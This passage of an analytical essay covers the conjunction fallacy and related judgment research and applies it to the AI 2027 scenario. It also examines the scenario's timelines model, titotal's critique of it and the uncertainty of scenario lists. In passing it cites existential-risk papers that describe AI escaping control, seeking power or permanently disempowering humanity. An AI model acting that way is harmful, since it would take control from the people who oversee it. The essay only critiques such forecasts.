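People make errors even when they see both statements together, which forgetfulness can't explain. In the best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight to rank, 85 per cent of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability made the same mistake. Training did help in a plainer version, where people rated each statement on a scale and only 36 per cent of graduate students with several statistics courses made the mistake.

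Expert knowledge did not prevent this mistake either. In another experiment, 103 doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a woman with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. Shortness of breath is typical of the condition, while partial paralysis is very unusual. On average over five problems of this kind, 91 per cent of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

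The two psychologists propose that people who are asked to judge probability judge resemblance instead. A feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda than a bank teller does, and one group's ranking of the statements by probability almost exactly matched another group's ranking by resemblance. When the researchers replaced the personality sketch with just "a 31-year-old woman", almost everybody answered correctly.

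An added detail often makes an event seem more likely by helping to explain it. In one study, 58 per cent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 per cent when the heart attack and the age belonged to different men, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack. A motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. One group considered whether he had killed an employee, and 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. Another group considered whether he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict.

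Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when a scenario includes a cause, people focus on how likely the effect is given that cause, rather than how likely both are. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an invasion of Poland, and a 40 per cent chance that relations would break down if it happened. The chance of both is 0.4 per cent, but 40 per cent is easier to think about because people naturally ask what would follow an invasion. They then start from the high number and come down, but not far enough. In a version of the heart-attack question, students who made the error estimated on average that 45 per cent of men were both over 55 and had had an attack, compared with the 59 per cent another group gave for the share who had had one among men over 55.

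Only some details make a story more convincing. In these experiments, adding a motive made an act seem more likely when the motive explained the act well, was fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people anyway. The researchers suspect that the oil example produced a small gap because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind. Details that clash make a story seem less likely. Students judged it less likely that a man was both bored by music and played jazz for a hobby than that either was true separately. Montgomery and Nelson therefore go too far when they say that a scenario seems more likely the more events it contains.

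The percentages also don't measure how often people make this error in ordinary life, since Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce it, as they acknowledge. They see proper uses for scenarios, such as stimulating the imagination or establishing that an outcome is possible, but warn against relying on them to estimate probabilities. One further reason they give is that scenarios favour outcomes that come about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. The plan's success seems more likely because a story can follow it from beginning to end, while any single account of its failure looks far-fetched.

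### Imagining an outcome

People can also become more confident in an outcome just by picturing it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but what students imagined did not affect their predictions of the team's record.

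Carroll also had some students explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no further difference. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture, whether or not anyone has worked out its causes. Koehler reviewed similar experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argued instead that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. Meanwhile, they interpret the problem as if the possibility were true, look for evidence relevant to it, and neglect the alternatives. Their confidence in it stays higher afterwards.

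If Koehler is right, writing a scenario should affect people more than reading one, since writers spend far longer supposing that it is true. His account also implies a problem for staged estimates, because supposing that the earlier claims are true may make them seem more likely. One precaution is to write down a probability for each claim before imagining the world that follows from it, and not to raise it afterwards without new evidence.

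The best-supported remedy is to look for reasons one might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them rate how sure they were of their choice. Some also wrote down reasons for or against it. Only reasons against the chosen answer brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy. These questions had known answers, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about forecasts. Still, it suggests that a reader of a scenario should write down several ways events could go differently before deciding how likely the story is. The two endings of *AI 2027* only partly do this for the reader, because they share a story until late 2027.

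### The dispute over the questions

Critics replied that many participants had sensibly answered a different question from the one intended. A person who sees "Linda is a bank teller" beside "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" may take the first to mean that she is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out this reading by changing the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement. This lowered the error rate, but 57 per cent of participants still made the error.

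Another possibility was that people do not use "probable" in the mathematician's sense. To test this, the two psychologists used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared on consecutive rolls in a series of twenty. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green to the front of that sequence, so it could not appear unless the first did. But its share of green looks more typical of the die, and 65 per cent of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. The problem used neither "probable" nor "and". However, few students seem to have noticed that one sequence contained the other, so the result shows a failure to see that the rule applied more than a refusal to apply it.

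The strongest evidence for the critics came from questions about counts. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for the combination. That share fell to 25 per cent when they asked how many of 100 men were in each group. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued more generally that many supposed biases shrink or vanish when people reason about frequencies. When he and Ralph Hertwig later described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the error disappeared.

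Kahneman and Tversky answered in 1996 that people who see both categories can work out that one contains the other. When separate groups each judged one category, they made the error again, even when asked for counts. Hertwig then objected that the question's phrase "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either category, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean only colleagues who are friends. In Munich he asked groups of 30 students about 1,000 women like Linda. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

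Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to test the question together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). They settled on the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't easily mean everyone in either category. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online. The table gives the average number of women out of 100 like Linda whom people put in each category. Each person judged only one of the three categories, sometimes along with unrelated "filler" categories such as schoolteachers.

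| Experiment | Fillers | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, first | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman. Hertwig proposed the second, without fillers, and its result matched his prediction. Kahneman admitted that this completely surprised him. He suggested that people read a phrase more carefully when they have only that phrase to judge, and proposed the third experiment, in which the error returned. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and left the estimate for the combination almost unchanged, so an experimenter might make the error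 appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. Hertwig conceded that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people could sometimes overcome the influence of resemblance.

The later, larger test mostly supports Kahneman on Linda. The error was about equally large with either wording, even without fillers. This result also counts against his explanation of the second experiment, which implies that people who had only one category to judge would read it carefully and get it right.

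But both teams also used a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans and Republican artists. "Artist" suits James as "feminist" suits Linda. Mellers and colleagues found no error for James in their first experiment but a clear one in their third, while Chandrashekar and colleagues found none. The effect is real, but it varies from case to case in ways that neither side can yet predict.

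The tests in which each person sees only one version matter most for scenarios, because readers of a detailed story about the future don't usually have a one-line version of the same outcome to compare it with. They also aren't asked in how many of 100 similar worlds the story would happen. The forecasters in Istanbul were in the same position.

### From Linda to *AI 2027*

Yudkowsky brought the finding into debates about future technology in two 2007 blog posts. In *Conjunction Fallacy* he used the Istanbul experiment as a warning about futurists, and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to his predictions. He also noted that the forecasters who considered only a diplomatic break had never seen the version with the invasion, so they could not have read theirs as "a break without an invasion". Critics of AI scenarios now use his warning about added detail against people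 who share his worries about AI.

In the companion post, "Burdensome Details", Yudkowsky thinks the forecasters should have been alarmed by the word "and", because each added detail is a burden on the prediction. He also suspects that people average the plausibility of the parts when they should add up their "absurdities", meaning the logarithms of their probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If an event has a 1 per cent chance and an independent detail has a 50 per cent chance, the probability of both is 0.5 per cent. Averaging the two logarithms and converting back to a probability gives about 7 per cent, so adding a likely detail makes an unlikely claim seem more likely.

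Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Nearly half thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either one. The average of two probabilities can't be higher than both of them. A fast second half would explain a fast mile, which fits the idea that people are judging a story.

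Marcus, who cites the Linda finding against *AI 2027*, thanks the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him spot the story's literary techniques. One is a shift from neutral to emotional language as the text goes on. Another is a change of subject. Marcus wants to know how anyone could build the system called Agent-3, but the story describes the president and his advisers seeing an early version at a briefing. The briefing makes the story more coherent but adds no evidence that such a system is possible. Marcus also contrasts the story with its technical appendix, which gives three forecasts of when AI will surpass human programmers. By his reading, only one gave even a 50 per cent chance of this happening by 2027, and he complains that readers could not tell this from the main text.

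These are fair criticisms of how the text presents its case, but Marcus cites no experiment in which people read an AI scenario and then gave probabilities, and none of the experiments described above used one. The claim that *AI 2027* makes its readers overconfident is therefore an inference from studies that asked about bank tellers, doctors' patients and Cold War diplomacy. The closest of those studies asked about two linked events in a single sentence, while *AI 2027* describes dozens of events over many pages. The scenario's causal structure gives some reason to expect the same effect. For example, the theft of OpenBrain's model is a plausible cause of a tighter race that many readers would not have thought of, and that kind of detail raised estimates in the 1983 study. But a long story also gives readers more places to stop believing it, and Marcus himself found each passage less likely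 than the one before.

A direct test would not be hard to run. One group could read the whole story and a second only a short statement of its ending, and both could then estimate the chance of that ending, however it came about. A third group could read an equally vivid story in which AI progress stalls. If readers of each long story became more confident in the outcome they had read about, the detail would be raising their confidence, as Marcus suspects. Some of that increase might be justified if they mentioned causes that the other readers had missed.

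Even a large effect in such a test would not be evidence that *AI 2027* is true or false. A motive makes an accusation more convincing whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and good storytelling would help a story about stalled progress as much as one about catastrophe. A reader who knows about the effect has reason to distrust a feeling that the story must be right, but a critic who argues that it is wrong needs evidence about its assumptions, such as how much AI systems can speed up AI research.

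## How assumptions enter a scenario and how far they can be supported

Scenario authors leave many of their assumptions unstated, so a critic has to find them before disputing them. Even when an author publishes every input to a forecast, it can be hard to tell which came from measurements and which from judgment.

### The dropped "if"

*If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's 2007 paper on nanotechnology and proposals to enhance human beings, describes one way an assumption can go unnoticed. An author begins a sentence by supposing that some technology becomes possible and ends it with a consequence that needs attention now. By then, the author is treating an improbable supposition as bound to happen.

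One of Nordmann's examples concerns research on ageing. It is reasonable to say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The shortened version turns this question about a possible future into an accusation that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder, however unlikely success may be.

Extending a trend can also hide the "if". Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen by concentrating. Users could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, such devices might match natural speech by 2020 at a similar rate of progress. Nordmann complains that the minutes contain neither a claim that this rate would last nor any doubt about it. "A similar rate" is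 also ambiguous. A gain of 38 bits every four years leads to 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. A twentyfold increase every four years leads to 1.4 million bits. Two measurements aren't enough to determine which is right, so any predicted date depends on the forecaster's choice of curve.

Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it. They didn't need to assume any scientific breakthrough. He wants people to look just as closely at the present conditions that determine whether an "if" can come true.

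A dated story like *AI 2027* narrates events as though they were happening, so nearly every sentence leaves out the "if." This storytelling convention doesn't deceive readers who remember that the whole text is conjecture. But by the part where a bioweapon is used, a reader has passed dozens of assumptions that weren't marked as such. This matters most when someone uses the end of the story to argue for action now.

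Nordmann also criticised a passage about AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought he was inferring that two outcomes are equally likely because neither is certain. That reading seems too harsh, since a person can consider a possibility while giving it a 10 per cent chance. But the quoted passage doesn't give a probability, and Nordmann was right to want a reason for one.

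The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on debating speculative technologies would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring and argued that people should direct their attention wherever it does the most good, which can include preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

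Roache has a good case against a ban, but her own standard requires authors to keep the "if". Suppose a disaster would cost £10 billion. Preventing it is worth up to £100 million if its probability is 1 per cent, but only £100,000 if its probability is one in 100,000. An author who drops the "if" leaves out the probability, which this calculation needs. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) gives the name "nontrivial probability gambit" to the argument that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, however many credible models imply low ones. The arithmetic is correct once a reader accepts the 1 per cent, so the dispute should be about where that figure came from.

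Other writers would permit speculation but limit its use. Armin Grunwald accepts speculation about future technology as long as authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. Hannah Maslen, in a piece for the Oxford Martin School, proposes that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the conclusions should stay theoretical. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, warns that unrealistic cases do harm in applied ethics if they divert attention from more urgent problems. Maslen's rule seems too strict for emergency planning, since the Dark Winter exercise exposed real shortages in hospitals by imagining a smallpox attack. Smallpox is a known disease, though, so the planners didn't have to guess what it does to people.

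### What 81 papers took for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) drew on Nordmann's criticism when they looked for background assumptions in academic writing on AI as an existential risk. In September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 188 papers, not counting duplicates, then excluded 78 based on their titles and abstracts and another 29 as unsuitable. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81.

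They found that many authors define AI by comparing it with people and treat success in games or tests as a sign of general ability. A considerable share refer to consciousness, sentience or autonomy when they describe AI escaping control, often assuming that machines will acquire these traits but not explaining how. Some describe a sudden jump in ability that leaves people little time to react. Calculated dates and probabilities are very common. One paper speculates that AI agents built on language models could cut the chance that badly aligned AI causes an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Almost none of the authors discuss the chips, investment, data centres and politics that AI development depends on.

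This last finding is the most useful, because these conditions could slow the growth that the other assumptions rely on. Thorstad wrote one of the few papers in the sample that discuss such limits. He argues that transistors are getting harder to shrink and that research yields less for the same effort, so the claim that growth in machine intelligence will accelerate for a long period needs extraordinary evidence.

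The review is weaker as evidence that the assumptions are unsupported. It mostly uses terms such as "many", "a considerable proportion" or "almost no", so a reader can't tell whether consciousness appears in 15 of the papers or 50, though the list of papers is public and someone else could count. It also shows more often that an assumption is disputed than that it is wrong or that an argument needs it. For example, philosophers disagree about whether better computation could ever produce consciousness, but Carlsmith's six premises concern systems that plan and seek power, and his argument doesn't require those systems to be conscious.

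The sample also excludes the blogs, books and commentaries that, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, dominate this debate. *AI 2027* came out after the search and would not have qualified anyway. It also gives considerable space to chips, spies and governments. Grba (2026) makes a broader attack in *Insidious Imaginaries*, linking speculation about AI to science fiction, religiosity and suspect business interests. An assumption's origin may be a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the assumption is true.

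Bareis and his colleagues also say that numerical models make claims about the future seem objective. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* is a good test of this because its authors published their inputs and code, and an outsider then examined both in detail.

### From a 15-minute task to a date

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, this event sets off rapid progress. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two methods.

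The simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. An AI with an 80 per cent horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters project this horizon forward until it is long enough for a superhuman coder, then add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast. They then move the date earlier to allow for AI helping with its own development. A program repeats the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

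| Input | Value in the original model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start, in 2025 | 15 minutes | METR's measurements |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent range of 2.5 to 9 | Judgment, informed by METR's trend |
| Shape of the curve | About 40 per cent for constant doubling times and 40 per cent for shrinking ones | Judgment |
| How much each doubling time shrinks, if it does | 10 per cent | Judgment |
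| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgment |
| Current speed of research on AI methods, compared with 2024 | About 1.1 times | Judgment |

Only the starting horizon came straight from data. The forecasters had some evidence about the doubling time, but METR's figures supported more than one estimate because the horizon had doubled every 7 months over 2019–2025 and every 3.5 months in 2024–2025. The length of task that a superhuman coder should manage can't be measured today. Lifland set his figure high because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work. A reader commenting on a later version on the AI Futures Project's blog defended ten years for a different reason, that it is about the most software engineering one person could do in a career. The reader also thought that an AI able to do a month's work in 20 minutes would already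 be superhuman.

If the doubling time is constant, the horizon grows exponentially. The other main curve is "superexponential", meaning faster than exponential, and in this model each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

which can never exceed 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon before the end of 2029, wherever it starts.

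The forecasters preferred a more complicated method called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time for the horizon to reach roughly half a month of work, and the time to cross several further gaps, such as handling larger and more complex projects. Their central estimates were about 18 months for the horizon step and 24.5 months for the gaps. They estimated each gap directly because no existing AI had crossed it.

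### titotal's criticisms

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of the model, after sending it to Lifland to check for errors. He mainly criticized the superexponential curve, which the forecasters had given about 40 per cent probability based on four arguments. They noted that METR's doubling time had recently fallen, and said that companies now released their models sooner after training them. They also suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks might need less new skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and that a superhuman AI might have an infinite horizon, though they had doubts about the last argument themselves.

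titotal found little in these arguments to support a steady 10 per cent reduction. A few fast months could be a temporary spurt, or the start of a new but constant rate. Long tasks might be harder for AI to learn, since there are fewer worked examples of them. And the point about earlier releases implied slower progress. If a model released in 2023 had been finished seven months earlier, while a recent one had waited only a month, then more time had passed between the two than their release dates suggest.

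When a Reddit user reran the simulation with an initial horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 extra doublings. Many runs still finished early because, on the superexponential curve with its central values, those doublings delay Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months. That delay is too short, since an AI that can do almost nothing should be much further from replacing a company's best programmer.

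titotal also ran the research speed-ups backwards. The model assumed that AI had already made research slightly faster and would speed it up much more as superhuman coding approached. When titotal extended this acceleration into the past, it implied that progress was about 66 per cent faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own guess was that AI tools had made progress on algorithms only 3 to 30 per cent faster. Because the model applied the same speed-ups to every curve, even its "exponential" version grew faster than an exponential. The superexponential version fitted METR's past measurements poorly once the speed-ups were included.

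The best example of a sensitivity analysis that could not have failed comes from a forecast of AI scores on RE-Bench. A sensitivity analysis changes a model's assumptions, singly or together, to see how far the result moves. The forecasters put the best human score at 1.5 and assumed that AI scores would eventually level off at 2.0. They tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But every ceiling they tried was above 1.5. If they had tried 1.4, AI would never have reached the human score. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, AI scores had almost reached it already. titotal didn't believe this result either, and took it as a sign that the early part of such a curve is very weak evidence of where it will flatten.

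The simulation used dates that the forecasters had typed in, not the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80 per cent range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic's dates ran from August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the fit had informed these estimates. A reader who saw the curve could easily have assumed that it produced the forecast.

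A graph published with the story caused similar confusion. It showed AI progress following a superexponential line, and members of the team posted new results on it as weak evidence for their forecast, but the line did not come from the model. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, whereas the model used 10 per cent. The graph also left out METR's two earliest AI systems, whose horizons the team considered too short to be meaningful.

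### How far the date moves

The next table shows the results of the simpler method's formula for several growth curves. The calculations use a working year of 2,000 hours, start from 15 minutes, and leave out the research speed-ups and the wait for the system to become cheap.

| Growth of the horizon | Months to reach 1.5 months of work | Months to reach 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 70 | 114 |
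| Doubles every 4.5 months | 45 | 73 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 5 per cent shorter | 36 | 51 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 10 per cent shorter | 29 | 37 |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each 15 per cent shorter | 24 | 28 |

The answers range from two years to nine and a half. The assumptions also interact, so changing one at a time can miss much of its effect. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of 80 about the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. That disagreement shifts the answer by 28 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, but by only 8 months with the 10 per cent reduction. Someone who tested the required horizon only with the reduction would conclude that it hardly mattered.

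More data would narrow some of this range, but a close fit to the past can't by itself identify the right curve. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements. Curve A has doubling times that start at 0.3855 years and shrink by 8.38 per cent each time. Curve B also speeds up but never becomes infinite. With t as the number of years since early 2025, they are

A: 9.5 minutes × (1 − 0.2174t)^(−7.92)

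B: 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

| Years from early 2025 | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 2 | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 4 working months | 27 hours |
| 4 | 800 working years | 5 working weeks |
| 5 | Already infinite | 10 working months |

Over the six years before 2025, the two curves never differ by more than about 15 per cent, far less than the uncertainty in such measurements. Yet A reaches Lifland's ten-year horizon in the second half of 2028, and B reaches it in 2031. METR had tested only 11 systems, too few to choose between these curves, let alone to estimate the nine or more inputs of the full model. titotal also drew a third kind of curve, which follows the same rise but then flattens at ten hours, so a superhuman coder never arrives.

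Later measurements can distinguish A from B, since the two differ more than threefold by early 2027. But those measurements come too late for a reader who had to act on the forecast in 2025, and there will still be multiple curves that fit the new data but diverge from each other later.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the errors, and agreed to several corrections. They removed the argument about earlier releases. They accepted that the graph didn't represent a typical run of their model and apologised for it. They also thought it plausible that RE-Bench should not be in the model. They replied that guessing RE-Bench's ceiling seemed better than making no fit.

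They still rejected the overall verdict that the model was bad and regarded a superhuman coder by 2027 as a serious possibility. They first said that the criticisms would not move their overall median much, then edited this to say that the criticisms might. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that, after corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the simpler method's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. This lengthened the predicted wait, measured from the story's publication in April 2025, from 28 months to 55.

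Lifland had revised the model before titotal's criticism appeared. In the revision, he allowed the 10 per cent reduction to vary, and his dates moved back by about two years. He also gave growth a roughly 90 per cent chance of eventually becoming superexponential, often after a delay. titotal welcomed the first change but could find no reason for the delayed switch.

The corrections seem less dramatic beside the forecasters' overall judgments, which never relied on the simpler method alone. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives medians of 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, Schwarz's own forecasting group, which worked on the same project. A reader quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the story's title very odd because the forecasters' medians were later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 within months of publication, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's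 *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

The team published a new model in December 2025 and now forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In January 2026 the team published a clarification in response to press reports of the new dates. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, it said the team had never been confident that AGI (AI with general, human-level ability) would arrive in 2027. The team's update for the first quarter of 2026 then moved the dates earlier. AI Productivity (2026) reports that the group's headline median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the three causes was a switch to a newer version of METR's tests.

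Lifland's median for AI taking over coding was 2030 in the spring of 2025, later moved to 2032, and was back at 2030 by the spring of 2026. The 2025 and 2026 forecasts use different milestones, so their dates aren't strictly comparable. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but when three months of news can move a median by a year and a half, readers shouldn't attach much importance to a difference of one year.

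### Written and unwritten guesses

The strongest defence of the model is that its assumptions are explicit enough for titotal to criticise. Anyone who privately feels that superhuman AI is five years away, or fifty, is also making assumptions about growth, but nobody else can see them and point out that a reduction in doubling times lacks a reason. The published code also let one reader, who wrote *The practical value of flawed models*, set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero before reading titotal's post, because the curve looked suspicious. The forecasters made a related argument in their reply, saying that the alternative to modelling was "vibes", and that vibes combined with modelling were better than vibes alone. They compared the project to war games about Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but may leave the players less surprised by one.

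This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't mean the resulting number deserves much trust. One participant in the discussion of titotal's post cited *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify spending cuts in the 2010s. Other economists later found that its spreadsheet had left several countries out of an average. They could correct the mistake because they could examine the spreadsheet, which supports the forecasters' argument. But by then the figure had influenced policy, perhaps more than an openly stated hunch would have. Similarly, close to a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the weeks after publication, and very few of them can have read the code.

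titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that it is hard to make such plans without at least a vague idea of how likely the different futures are. He has a point, since nobody can prepare equally for everything. But a vague idea doesn't have to come from one model. Another participant suggested using many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving this one very little weight among them.

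### A test for false precision

A number is falsely precise if it is more exact than its author's knowledge justifies. One way to detect this is to make reasonable changes to the assumptions that nobody can check and see how much the result changes. Inputs that came from measurements can keep their measured ranges. For each of the others, a forecaster can ask people who disagree for a value they would defend, then vary all of these inputs together. If the predicted date moves by seven years, the forecaster shouldn't name a specific month.

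The story's claim that a superhuman coder will arrive in March 2027 cannot be supported, because modest changes to the curve or the required horizon move the date by years. The claim that one will probably arrive within ten years has better support, since even the slowest growth considered above, a doubling every 7 months, reaches Lifland's required horizon in nine and a half years. But that claim still depends on growth continuing, and it fails on titotal's flattening curve. The weaker claim that nobody could safely rule out a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 held up against nearly all the criticism in the 2025 dispute, because several curves that fitted the data allowed for one by then. That may be enough to justify some preparation, though many readers will have taken a much stronger claim from a story with a year in its title.

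The test can mislead when the people choosing the values share an outlook, because they may agree on a narrow range that is wrong, as the RE-Bench ceilings illustrate. Some of the values should therefore come from critics. The test also can't detect a mistaken premise that all the models share. Every date in this dispute assumes that METR's horizons measure what matters in a programmer, and changing the curve would not reveal a mistake about that. Stability is not always a good sign either. A forecast should change little when its author changes an arbitrary choice, but it should change a lot when today's AI is assumed to be billions of times less capable, and under that assumption the superexponential curve moved by only eight months.

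## Why a long list of cases can look complete when it is not

A list of ten or a hundred alternative AI futures can leave out what matters most, and readers find an omission harder to notice than a doubtful claim. Such a list still seems a natural way to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, which titotal recommended, because it doesn't depend on one growth curve or one date.

### How lists grow

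Suppose a planner names ten uncertain factors, such as how fast AI improves and how governments respond, and gives each one five possible values. There are then 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible combinations. Someone who read one a minute, day and night, would need more than 18 years to finish. An eleventh factor with five values would raise the total to about 49 million.

All 9.8 million futures are combinations of only 50 entries on the planner's sheet. If the planner forgot a factor, none of the futures includes it, so a long list of futures is no evidence that the planner chose the entries well.

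Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, estimates that people can reason through combinations of at most about four to six factors by hand. Its review describes a study by Hua and Belfield of whether EU competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. They had four factors with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations, so they mostly considered one factor at a time. Doing so saves work but can hide how factors interact. For example, a person might generally prefer human-level AI to arrive in 20 years instead of five, but prefer the earlier date if making AI safe turns out to be easy.

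### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis is a method for reducing such a list without reading all of it. The planner lists the factors and the values each could take, strikes out pairs of values that cannot occur together, and groups the remaining combinations into a few scenarios. Checking pairs instead of full combinations saves most of the work. Ten factors with five values each give 1,125 pairs to check, and striking out one pair removes 390,625 combinations. A pair struck out by mistake removes just as many combinations, which nobody will then review.

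In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied a version of this method to advanced AI. They used 14 factors, including the speed of progress, the leading region and the state of international governance. They report 47 values for these factors and 15,116,544 combinations, but that total comes from four factors with four values and ten with three, which makes only 46 values. If the missing value belongs to a factor counted as having three, the total is 20,155,392. One more value on a questionnaire can add about five million combinations, which shows how little such totals mean.

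The researchers asked experts in government and the private sector to rate the likelihood and impact of each value separately, then averaged the ratings of the two values in each pair. This average can't show whether the two are likely to occur together. Suppose experts rate a sudden jump in AI ability at 2 out of 5 for likelihood, and the continued use of today's methods at 4. The pair scores 3, whether today's methods make a sudden jump more likely or rule it out.

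Kilian and colleagues removed logically inconsistent pairs in a separate step and looked for correlations. But their data on how the factors relate were experts' opinions, as Convergence Analysis points out, so the resulting scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts are. The analysis produced four scenarios, called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". A reader who hears that a computer reduced 15 million possibilities to these four may forget that they summarise a survey.
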